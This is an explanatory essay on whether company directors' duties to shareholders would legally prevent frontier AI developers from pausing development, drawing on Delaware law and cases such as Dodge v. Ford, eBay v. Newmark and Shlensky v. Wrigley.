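# Would duties to shareholders stop companies from agreeing to pause AI development?

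## The claim, and the company law needed to test it

Company directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its shareholders. Under a widespread view, which lawyers call shareholder primacy, directors must put shareholders' financial benefit above other aims. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some AI companies have called for a pause in AI development, a temporary halt or deliberate slowdown in training or releasing the most capable models. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train such models, and most of them have investors who expect a return. A common objection to a pause is therefore that directors could not lawfully agree to one even if they wanted to.

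### What the proposals ask for

The first well-known proposal was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in early 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Yicai Global, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No firm policy followed, and within months Musk had launched his own AI company (Gizmodo, *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development*). In October 2025, a group that included Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and several senior AI researchers called on the laboratories to stop pursuing superintelligence, arguing that it could escape human control (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*).

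Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a more guarded proposal on June 4, 2026. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that AI systems may before long design their own successors, and that humanity would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier work so that safety research and institutions can catch up. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. Developers would be tempted to cheat, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.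 *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a client note from the law firm Shumaker, points out that the company did not commit to pausing alone, and that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier.

The following month 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and senior staff at Meta and Google DeepMind. They said that intense competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone, and did not mention duties to shareholders. People close to the decisions therefore seem to regard competition as the larger obstacle, though this is only mild evidence that it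 is, since most of the signatories are presumably not lawyers.

How company law applies to a pause depends partly on who else is pausing. In a unilateral pause, one company decides on its own to stop or slow down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it postponed pre-training (the first, large-scale stage of training) for its next model until at least January. In a parallel pause, several companies slow down around the same time, each for its own reasons and without promising the others anything. In an agreed pause, the companies promise one another that they will stop or slow down.

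A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic conceded in June that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. If rivals have to pause too, the company keeps its position and loses mainly time, so a board should find an agreed pause easier to defend to shareholders. However, an agreement between rivals is also subject to competition law, which is separate from company law. Anthropic's conditional offer falls between a unilateral and an agreed pause, because the company has said publicly what it expects to do if others do the same but has promised nothing to any particular rival.

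### The claim in four steps

The objection from company law is easier to test when its steps are written out:

1. Directors must maximise the value of the company for its shareholders.
2. A pause lowers that value.
3. Courts would enforce the duty against directors who paused.
4. Companies therefore cannot agree to pause, whatever their directors want.

The first step in the claim is that companies have a duty to try to maximise profits for shareholders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that, as he understood it, the big companies have this duty. He was speaking in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which CEOInterviews transcribed as *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*. He said the companies are "legally required to try and do that", rather than legally required not to wipe out human beings. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an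 article that prints the same remarks, adds his view that Anthropic is "caught in a bind" because it needs to raise money to compete. Company directors sometimes talk in similar terms. In *AI Guardrails and Corporate Governance*, Betsy Atkins, who has sat on many boards, describes loyalty to shareholders as a duty to build a corporation that "maximizes opportunity within the law", although she says the board must use its business judgment to draw the line between that duty and the company's other values.

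In June 2026 Gizmodo applied the idea to a pause. It argued that once Anthropic listed its shares, the law would require it to do what is best for shareholders, and that few people see slowing down during an AI boom as a winning long-term strategy. Those are steps one and two. Neither Hinton nor Gizmodo explained step three, which is who would enforce the duty and how, and the conclusion does not follow without it. The emphasis on listing is also a little misleading, because directors of private corporations owe fiduciary duties too, and a listing mostly changes who the shareholders are.

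Step two, the claim about money, is less certain than it looks. A pause delays revenue and may lose customers, but it may also keep the company from releasing a model that does serious and expensive harm. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced its delay in November. One market reaction is weak evidence about long-run value, and a delay of some weeks is short, but investors evidently do not always treat a pause as a loss.

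Founders of AI companies have worried that profit-minded shareholders could challenge directors who put safety first. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) calls that concern "largely overstated". He bases this on how a corporation divides power and what a court will review.

### Who decides in a corporation

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners. It holds property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Shareholders supply money in return for shares, elect the board of directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. They do not run the business, and they normally cannot order the board to release or withhold a model. The board appoints the chief executive and makes the final decisions on strategy. The company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, sets how many votes each class of shares carries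 and can alter some of the default rules of company law.

Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares or elect different directors without showing that anyone broke the law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", Fortune (2026) reported in February, but that none can do so alone, because competitors would take their place and investors would immediately oust them. A June article in Fortune (2026) also judged a coordinated pause unlikely, with three of the main laboratories nearing stock-market listings. Both predictions may be right, but they concern what investors would do to a board. The law can still allow a decision that leads investors to remove the directors, so only a lawsuit would test the claim about legal duties.

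### The duties, and what a court will review

The duty of care requires directors to gather the relevant information, consider alternatives and give each decision reasonable attention. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and forbids them from using their position for private gain. Loyalty includes a duty of oversight, under which directors must try in good faith to monitor the company's main legal and safety risks.

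In Delaware, the US state whose law matters most here, directors owe these duties to shareholders as investors in that one corporation. An opinion of the Delaware Courts contrasts this rule with one that a shareholder had proposed, under which directors would serve investors who own a little of everything. Directors would then have to count the damage their company does to the whole economy, because their shareholders own the rest of it too. Under the firm-specific rule they don't have to, so a company can profit from pollution or from a dangerous AI model. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies might well gain from a pause that averts a disaster and costs one developer money, but that developer's board has no duty to protect the fund's other holdings. The board needs a reason for the pause that is connected to the value of its own company.

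Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that disinterested directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith decided properly. It will not review the merits, so the directors' reasons do not have to convince a judge. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, quote a Delaware formulation of this presumption from 1924. Directors lose the protection if they commit fraud, deal in their own interest, are grossly negligent or decide without being reasonably informed. How much information to collect is partly a business judgment too, because research takes time and money, but courts insist on a minimum. Helleringer and Möslein expect that minimum to rise as AI makes analysis cheaper.

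Under the rule, a shareholder challenging a pause would have to show a fault in how the board made the decision, not just a bad result. Suppose a board reads its safety team's test results, asks what a six-month delay would cost, considers a limited release instead and then votes for the delay. A shareholder who thinks this was a blunder does not have a case merely because the company went on to lose billions. The shareholder could have a case if the directors had voted in ten minutes without any briefing papers, or if those who pressed for the delay owned large stakes in a competitor.

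A shareholder who sues usually has to bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, in most cases against its own directors. The theory is that bad management injures the company first and the shareholders only through it. Because the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally controls the company's claims, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Any damages also go to the company, so an investor with 1 percent of the shares who wins $100 million for the company gains roughly $1 million, before legal costs.

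Many charters also contain an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows these clauses, but they cannot excuse disloyalty, acts in bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. Where a charter has such a clause, a shareholder seeking damages from the directors over a pause has to prove disloyalty or bad faith, because even gross carelessness is not enough. The clause covers only damages, so a court could still in principle order a board to change course.

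Weiss bases his denial on much of this. He argues that even under a strict reading of shareholder primacy, directors may give weight to safety if they can plausibly justify it as maximising long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Startups can also have investors sign covenants not to sue, and investors in Silicon Valley seldom take founders to court because they fear for their own reputations. Reputation is a weaker deterrent once a company lists its shares and anyone can buy them. The long-term value argument protects only boards that can make that case plausibly. Weiss is writing about safety and ethics in general, and a board could easily make the case for a short delay before a risky release. It would be much harder for a board that stopped its main business for years and said openly that it was doing so for humanity at its shareholders' expense.

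### Delaware and the developers' legal forms

In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. Delaware law therefore applies to the directors of a San Francisco company incorporated in Delaware. Most large American public companies incorporate in Delaware, and so do most startups, which Weiss attributes to tax, investors' expectations and lower transaction costs. Delaware also has a specialised business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges decide such cases without a jury.

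Fiduciary duties vary with legal form as well as with place. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit. OpenAI took this form in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent can appoint and remove directors, according to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), and *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) says the parent appoints all of them. Anthropic gave a special class of shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is run by financially disinterested trustees. Under the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. *Artificial Intelligence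 Developments in the Law* (*Harvard Law Review*) interprets both designs as attempts to offset the pressure to maximise profit by giving boards unusually wide discretion.

| Developer | Place of incorporation | Legal form | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (since October 2025) | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic (2023 plan) | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects up to three of five directors; other shareholders elect the rest |
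| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind (as of 2025) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes |
| Meta (as of 2025) | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |

Alphabet and Meta have no stated public benefit to weigh against profit, so step one applies to them most directly. But the threat Russell describes is weaker at both companies, because outside investors can sell their shares or sue but cannot outvote the founders to replace the board.

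## Ford and Craigslist: the rulings that support a duty to seek profit

Two American rulings, on Ford and Craigslist, give the best legal support to the first step of the claim, that directors must maximise the company's value for its shareholders. In each, the people who controlled a very successful company wanted to run it partly for the public, and minority shareholders sued and won at least part of their case. Both rulings contain strong language about profit, but the judges' orders were narrower and let part of the controlling owners' plan stand.

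### Henry Ford's dividend and his factory

By 1916 the Ford Motor Company was earning more cash than it could readily use. It made about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds, according to the statement of facts in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the shares. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who had invested when the company began in 1903, together owned 10 percent and no longer had a seat on the board.

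The company paid regular dividends of $1.2 million a year, and between 1911 and 1915 it also paid special dividends totaling $41 million. Ford then decided to stop the special dividends indefinitely. He also cut the price of the car from $440 to $360, although the company could not meet demand at the old price. He planned to roughly double the main plant and to build a smelter so the company could make its own iron. He said he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system as widely as possible.

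The Dodges asked for half of the cash, did not get it, and sued in November 1916. They wanted the court to make the company pay out at least three-quarters of its cash surplus and to stop the expansion. They said that Ford was running the business for the benefit of workers and car buyers, and that dividends were so low that they could sell their shares only for less than the shares were worth.

Ford made a respectable business case, at least in his written answer to the lawsuit. He said that the company had prospered by cutting its price almost every year and that it was far behind on its orders. It could make at most 10,000 trucks that year, while its sales department thought it could sell 100,000. He expected the smelter to halve the cost of iron and save nine or ten dollars on each car.

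Ford was much less careful in the witness box. *Introduction to Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (Kawaguchi, 2014) reprints the cross-examination. The brothers' lawyer asked what the company was for, if not for profits, and Ford replied that it was "organized to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned". He also said that the company did not seem able to keep its profits down. When the lawyer asked if he knew of any law about doing people good by manufacturing cars, Ford said he didn't know very much about law.

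The trial court gave the brothers most of what they wanted. In December 1917 it ordered a special dividend of $19,275,385.96, half of the company's cash surplus, less the special dividends the company had paid since the lawsuit began. It also banned the smelter and any further growth in the company's fixed assets.

Justice Ostrander (1919) wrote the majority opinion on appeal in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. He started from the ordinary rule that directors decide on dividends and a court steps in only for fraud, bad faith, or an abuse of discretion amounting to either. He calculated that the whole expansion would cost about $24 million, and that paying for it all at once would still have left the company nearly $30 million in cash, with more arriving every day. He upheld the dividend because the company had no use for that money. The dividend went to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings,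 so Ford himself stood to collect about $11 million and the Dodges about $1.9 million.

Ostrander wrote the famous passage on profit in reply to Ford's lawyers, who had argued that humanitarian motives do not make an otherwise lawful expense unlawful. He accepted this for incidental spending, such as a hospital for employees, but distinguished such spending from a general plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others. A business corporation, he wrote, exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that purpose, but they may not replace it with a different one.

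People who quote this passage often leave out that the court also lifted the ban on the smelter and the expansion. Ostrander noted that the company could raise its prices again at any time, that businesses often have to plan far ahead, and that Ford's management had a good record. "The judges are not business experts," he wrote. He also counted prices among the details that the law leaves to directors, and the court let the $80 price cut stand, although he estimated that it would cost the company at least $48 million in a year. So the court let Ford build the factory and sell the cheaper cars even after he had told it about his philanthropic aims.

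A pause is more like the factory and the price cut than the dividend, because it concerns what a company makes and when it sells it. But Ford was spending money to produce more cars, and his plan could easily have paid off, whereas a developer that stops training models has less to sell. The dividend part of the ruling would matter most to a developer that halted its largest training runs, kept the unspent billions and refused to return any of it to investors.

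The Michigan ruling does not bind courts in Delaware, and Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, argues that American courts never paid it much attention. Law reviews cited it 1,145 times between 1919 and 2019, but their interest grew sharply only after 1980 and did not spread to judges. Rhee calls the court's remark about profit gratuitous. He sees the case as an ordinary dispute about minority oppression, in which a controlling owner abuses his power over the other shareholders. This reading fits the facts well, and the ruling alone would be a weak basis for a general duty to seek profit. However, a Delaware judge took a very similar view of corporate purpose 91 years later.

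### Craigslist and the shareholder who wanted more

Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, was a profit-making company that made little effort to increase its profits. Nearly all of its listings were free. It charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and it sold no advertising space to other companies. It had about 34 employees but was the most widely used site of its kind in the United States.

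Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together owned 71.6 percent of the shares. The auction company eBay owned the other 28.4 percent. It paid $32 million for this stake in 2004, according to Chancellor Chandler's 2010 opinion in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. Half of the money went to the previous holder, who had wanted Craigslist to charge for more of its services, and Newmark and Buckmaster took $8 million each. The agreement allowed eBay to compete with Craigslist, but eBay would lose some of its rights as an investor if it did.

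eBay launched a rival site in the United States in June 2007. Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and eBay answered that it would prefer to buy the rest of Craigslist. Over the next six months he and Newmark worked with their lawyers on a response, and in January 2008 they adopted three measures without warning eBay:

- A rights plan, or "poison pill", would let shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if eBay acquired even 0.01 percent more of the company or if any outsider reached 15 percent. This discouraged outsiders from buying eBay's whole stake.
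- A staggered board put one of the three directors' seats up for election each year. Until then shareholders could cast all their votes for a single candidate, so eBay's 28.4 percent was enough to win one seat of three. It was not enough when only one seat was open.
- A share issue offered one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave Craigslist a right of first refusal, meaning the right to match any outside offer. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted, eBay declined, and eBay's stake fell to 24.9 percent.

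Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, cancelled the poison pill and the share issue but upheld the staggered board. The results differed partly because he applied a different test to each measure.

He examined the share issue most strictly, because Newmark and Buckmaster had approved it as directors and benefited from it as shareholders. They therefore had to prove that it was entirely fair to eBay, but they could not. Their own shares were already subject to rights of first refusal, so they gave up little, whereas eBay would have had to give up its freedom to sell.

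Chandler reviewed the staggered board under the business judgment rule, so any rational business purpose was enough to uphold it. Keeping a competitor's nominee out of meetings where directors discussed confidential plans was a rational purpose. He said it did not matter that Newmark and Buckmaster could have protected those plans in other ways.

Chandler made his remarks about corporate purpose when he reviewed the poison pill. Delaware courts apply an intermediate test to such defences, under which directors must show that they were pursuing a proper corporate aim and that their response was reasonable. Newmark and Buckmaster said they wanted to protect Craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs and start charging users. Chandler found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing. He also held that concern for people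 other than shareholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". In his view, the two men had proved that they personally did not think Craigslist should be about maximising shareholders' wealth, but had made no serious attempt to show that its culture led to value for shareholders.

Chandler said he admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but he thought an ordinary for-profit corporation should not be used for pure philanthropy once it had other shareholders who wanted a return. They had chosen that legal form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. The form obliged them to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. The law firm Morris James (2010) concluded in *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* that people who want to run a company as a hobby should not take money from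 investors with other aims.

Craigslist did not have to start charging for its free listings. eBay had not asked for that, and Chandler wrote that under the business judgment rule his court does not question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. He also outlined a business case for the free listings: they attract the users who make New York property brokers willing to pay. The ruling leaves open whether that argument would have succeeded if eBay had challenged the free listings directly. The founders might well have won, although their admitted lack of interest in shareholders' wealth would have made their defence harder.

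### Why the owners lost

In both cases the controlling owners had openly rejected shareholders' financial interest as the company's aim, or at least had given the court good reason to think they had. Ford could outvote the Dodges, who could not easily sell their shares. Newmark and Buckmaster could outvote eBay, and the poison pill made eBay's stake harder to sell in one piece. The measures the courts reversed affected the minority's rights as investors, by withholding cash or by restricting and diluting their shares.

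A pause would normally treat all shares alike, so a founder with a large holding would lose more money than anyone else. That makes it harder to accuse him of enriching himself at the minority's expense. Ford made this argument to the newspapers in 1916, saying he could not cost the Dodges $10 without costing himself $58 (Kawaguchi lists the article among the sources on the case). He still lost on the dividend, because a controlling owner may care about something other than money and may be willing to reduce the value of everyone's shares, including his own, to get it.

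Both rulings are relevant to public companies as well as to small groups of owners who have fallen out. Chandler noted that fiduciary duties apply whether a company trades on the stock market or belongs to a few people. Among the frontier developers, Meta under Mark Zuckerberg has the ownership structure closest to Ford's. If he announced that Meta would stop training frontier models for the good of humanity, whatever it cost the other shareholders, they could cite both rulings against him. Unlike the Dodges, they could also sell their shares on the market the same day, though probably at a lower price.

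### Does a duty to maximise profit exist?

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether directors have a duty to seek profit. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, wrote in a 2012 article that the duty of loyalty requires directors to "pursue a good faith strategy to maximize profits for the stockholders", though they may take a long-term view of how to do it. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also holds that the law makes shareholder wealth the purpose of the corporation, but he thinks judges should almost never review how directors pursue it.

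The law professor Lynn Stout argued in 2008 that law schools should stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford* as a statement of the law. In her view, the court's remark about profit was not needed to decide the case, and the business judgment rule lets directors sacrifice profit in practice. Earlier, she and the economist Margaret Blair had argued that employees, lenders and others commit themselves to a company along with its shareholders, and that all of them need a board to divide the gains without favouring any one group. On this account, the board owes its loyalty to the corporation as a whole, and shareholders have no enforceable right to the highest possible profit.

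Both sides cite a remark by the US Supreme Court in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to providing staff with health insurance that covered certain contraceptives. Some lower-court judges had reasoned that a for-profit corporation cannot exercise religion because its purpose is simply to make money. The Supreme Court's majority disagreed. It called making money a central objective of for-profit corporations, but said that modern corporate law does not require them to pursue it "at the expense of everything else". A company may, for example, spend more on pollution control than the law requires.

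The Court's remark in *Hobby Lobby* supports Stout and Blair, but it applies only if the owners agree. Hobby Lobby's owners did, and no outside investor complained. The remark is therefore compatible with *eBay*, where Chandler observed that nobody could have objected if the two founders had been the only shareholders affected. The Court's remark also does not bind Delaware courts on directors' duties.

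A 2025 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Is There Really a Fiduciary Duty to Destroy the Climate?*, applies the argument to climate change. It argues that the duty exists wherever burning fossil fuels maximises profit, and calls for the law to change. Yet it accepts that the business judgment rule and the obstacles to shareholder lawsuits leave directors considerable freedom to adopt climate-friendly policies. It also cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's suggestion that directors may have a privilege, but no duty, to consider the climate. If the same holds for AI, company law allows directors to pause for safety reasons, within the limits of business judgment, but does not require them to.

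Strine and Bainbridge are more accurate about what Delaware judges say a corporation is for. The Court of Chancery repeated in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) that directors' duties are to promote the company's value for the benefit of shareholders, not other groups. Stout and Blair are more accurate about what happens when a shareholder dislikes an ordinary business decision, which is usually nothing. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), for instance, an Illinois court refused to intervene when a baseball club declined to install floodlights. The first step of the claim is therefore true only in a weak form. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have to aim at shareholders' long-term benefit, but they do not have to choose whatever looks most profitable, and courts will rarely check.

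Belief in a duty to maximise profit can still affect what companies do. The CLS Blue Sky Blog cites research which found that learning profit maximisation as the "truth" about fiduciary duty affects how willing business people are to support social or environmental causes that do not raise profits. Directors who believe they must maximise profit may therefore turn down a pause that a court would have allowed.

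### What a board writes down

Two boards of ordinary Delaware corporations might each vote to delay their next frontier model by a year. The first records that AI is advancing too fast for humanity's good, that the delay will cost shareholders billions, and that the directors accept this because humanity matters more. The second records that tests found a dangerous capability the company cannot yet control. An accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke regulation that would cost more than a year's delay. The second board also records the alternatives it weighed and sets a date to review its decision.

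The second board would be very difficult to challenge because it has looked into the matter and its reasons concern the company's own future. The first board's own statements would supply most of the case against it. Ostrander thought it obvious that courts should intervene where directors avow a purpose of sacrificing shareholders' interests, and Chandler refused to accept a policy that admittedly did not seek to maximise the company's value. A shareholder could argue that the first board had knowingly abandoned its duty of loyalty, and an exculpation clause would not protect the directors from damages for such a breach.

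Even so, it is unclear what the shareholder would win. The Michigan court ordered a dividend, and Chandler cancelled two measures without awarding damages. An order to resume training a model would interfere with a business far more than either ruling did, and damages would require an estimate of what an unfinished model would have earned. A judge might declare the pause a breach of duty and leave the directors to reconsider it.

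The first board could also have strengthened its position by giving an honest business reason for its decision. If its model might cause a catastrophe, preventing it would protect the company and its shareholders too. This reason is weaker if rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, because the company would then bear the cost of the delay without preventing the disaster. An agreed pause would largely solve this problem because rivals would delay too.

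There is some truth in the objection that this makes the duty a matter of wording. The two boards took the same decision with the same consequences, and one is safer only because it had better lawyers. Ford's written defence gave sound commercial reasons for his plan, and he damaged that defence mainly by talking. The business judgment rule makes the problem worse, because it requires only a rational purpose, and courts need not decide which of several motives mattered most.

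But Newmark and Buckmaster had good lawyers too. They received at least four formal memoranda over six months, and at trial they defended the poison pill by appealing to corporate culture because that argument had succeeded in an earlier takeover case. After nine days of evidence, Chandler concluded that the distinctive culture was a fiction invoked for the trial. He applied a stricter test than a pause would normally face, and the directors had to prove their case. Under the business judgment rule, the shareholder would have to prove bad faith, which is much harder. Still, emails, board papers and the many interviews that heads of AI companies give can supply that proof.

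Directors also don't have to pretend that they care only about money. Ostrander had no doubt that philanthropic feelings had influenced Ford's policy, but he let the expansion proceed because he was not convinced that their effect on the business threatened the shareholders. A director may therefore vote for a pause mainly because she fears for humanity, if she also honestly believes it is good for the company in the long run. The duty becomes an obstacle when she does not believe that. If a board expects a five-year halt to ruin the company, and expects rivals to build the same models anyway, it has no honest business reason to agree. Agreeing would breach its duty, and inventing a reason would also falsify the minutes.

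## The Chicago Cubs without floodlights: how courts treat a company that holds back

In 1966 the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team that never played home games at night, because their president, Philip K. Wrigley, refused to install lights in the stadium. A shareholder sued to force him to. *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) is closer to a dispute over a pause than the Ford and Craigslist cases, because the shareholder complained only that the company could have been making more money, not that the majority had withheld dividends or diluted his shares.

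### The lawsuit over the lights

William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer, owned two shares in the club, a gift from his father on his fourteenth birthday, according to Above the Law's *Wrigley Field at 100* (2014). Wrigley owned about 80 percent. Shlensky brought a derivative suit against the directors, seeking damages and an order to install lights and schedule night games.

Shlensky pointed out that the other nineteen teams all played at night, and that 932 of the 1,620 major league games in 1966 were night games. The Cubs had lost money on their baseball operations from 1961 to 1965, which he blamed on poor home attendance. The Chicago White Sox, who generally played their weekday games at night, drew similar crowds to the Cubs at weekends but much larger ones during the week. He said the club could easily borrow the money for the lights and would more than earn it back.

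According to Shlensky, Wrigley opposed lights because he thought that baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the stadium. Wrigley had allegedly admitted that he was not interested in whether lights would benefit the club financially. Shlensky alleged that the other directors knew this and let him have his way.

The trial court dismissed the suit without hearing evidence, and the Illinois Appellate Court agreed. At that stage judges have to accept the specific facts alleged in a complaint as true, so the appellate court assumed Wrigley had said all of this. It also looked at Delaware's standards, because the club was a Delaware corporation, and concluded that courts should not interfere unless the directors' conduct at least borders on fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

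The judges then suggested business reasons of their own. Spectators might stay away from a stadium in a poor neighbourhood, and the club had a long-run interest in the value of its property. They said they were not deciding that Wrigley was right, because that was "beyond our jurisdiction and ability". Shlensky had relied on *Dodge v. Ford*, but the judges replied that the Michigan court in that case had also refused to interfere with Ford's plans for expansion.

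Shlensky also left the cost of running the lights out of his calculation, which covered only the extra ticket sales and the cost of installation. He never alleged that the other teams' night games were profitable. In 1962 the Cubs' losses shrank even though attendance fell. The judges therefore found that he had not properly alleged any harm to the company. They also rejected his argument that the directors were negligent for not copying other teams. "Mere failure to 'follow the crowd'" was not a breach of duty, even at a company losing money. A developer that stopped training while its rivals continued could cite this passage.

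Fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest would have changed the case. If the directors had lied to shareholders about the cost of lights, a city ordinance had required lights, or Wrigley had owned part of the White Sox, the court would have had a reason to stop presuming good faith and let Shlensky gather evidence. Shlensky could still have lost, but with a stake in the White Sox, Wrigley would probably have had to prove that his refusal to install lights was fair to the Cubs.

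A Delaware judge today might worry more about Wrigley's alleged admission. In a 2006 case about a Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue a purpose other than the corporation's best interests. A president who does not care whether a decision helps his company comes close to doing that. The Illinois judges avoided the problem by considering how daytime baseball might benefit the club, whatever Wrigley's motives were. Chancellor Chandler was much less generous to Craigslist's founders, so a board that wants to pause should not count on a judge to think of business reasons for it.

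The Wrigley family sold the Cubs in 1981 to the Tribune Company, which wanted night games, but a state law and a city ordinance blocked them. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld both measures in October 1985, according to a history by the Illinois Courts. The club did not turn on its lights until July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lights at Wrigley Field Have Bright Start*.

### Disney and the Florida schools bill

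A Delaware judge showed similar deference in 2023, in a dispute over a much more controversial decision. In early 2022 Florida's legislature passed a bill that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in schools. Disney, one of the state's largest employers, took no public position at first, which infuriated many of its employees. The board held a special meeting, and the next day the chief executive, Robert Chapek, announced that the company opposed the bill. The legislature responded by voting to dissolve the special district that had let Disney govern the land around its Florida resort, though the state later took control of the district instead.

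Kenneth Simeone, a Disney shareholder since 1973, asked to inspect the company's records. He suspected that the directors had put their own beliefs ahead of shareholders' interests or ignored a known risk. Disney gave him board minutes and some of its policies, but he sued for more, including emails. In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, Will (2023) turned him down. She found that the request served the purposes of the lawyers who had recruited him, not his own, and that he already had the essential documents. He had also shown no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing and was only "critiquing a business decision".

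Will noted that silence also carried risks, since it could have damaged morale among the people whose work Disney depends on. A board may consider employees' interests if doing so is rationally related to long-term value. She also rejected the objection that several directors were involved with organisations that opposed the bill, because belonging to a nonprofit does not by itself create a conflict of interest. By the same reasoning, a shareholder could not disqualify a developer's director merely for having ties to a group that works on AI risk. The shareholder would need some evidence that those ties had led the director to act against the company's interests.

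The ruling is a limited precedent for a pause. It settled only a request for records, and nobody had explicitly threatened the special district before Disney spoke out, whereas a board that pauses knows beforehand that the decision will be expensive. Will's reasoning about weighing risks also applies to known costs, but she did not have to apply it to a large loss that the directors had expected.

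### A suit over a six-month halt

Suppose the board of a listed AI developer votes to halt frontier training for six months. The company is an ordinary Delaware corporation with nine directors and an exculpation clause in its charter. Its shares fall by 15 percent, and a shareholder consults a lawyer.

The shareholder would probably start with a records request, because she would need specific facts later and could not yet question witnesses. *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc* (Wright, 2025) explains the rules, which Delaware's legislature tightened in March 2025. She must send a written demand under oath, give a proper purpose and describe the records she wants. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, she can go to the Court of Chancery. Apart from the list of shareholders, she can normally get only nine kinds of document, including board minutes, the papers directors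 received before a decision and questionnaires about directors' independence. To get emails, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

She also needs a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, and a fall in the share price is not enough. If the board kept good minutes, they may help the directors more than they help her. The company can also insist that any later complaint incorporate everything it handed over, which makes it harder for her to build a case on one careless remark. But if there are no minutes, the court can order the company to produce their "functional equivalent", which might well mean the directors' messages to one another, so a board that writes nothing down to protect itself could end up exposing more.

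Next, she must ask the board to sue, unless that demand would be futile. Under a test the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2021, the court considers each director separately. A director cannot judge the claim fairly if he received a material personal benefit from the pause or faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it. Nor can he if he lacks independence from someone in either position. She has to disqualify at least half the board, here five of the nine directors. If she makes the demand and the board refuses, the business judgment rule protects the refusal too. Her case would most likely end at this stage.

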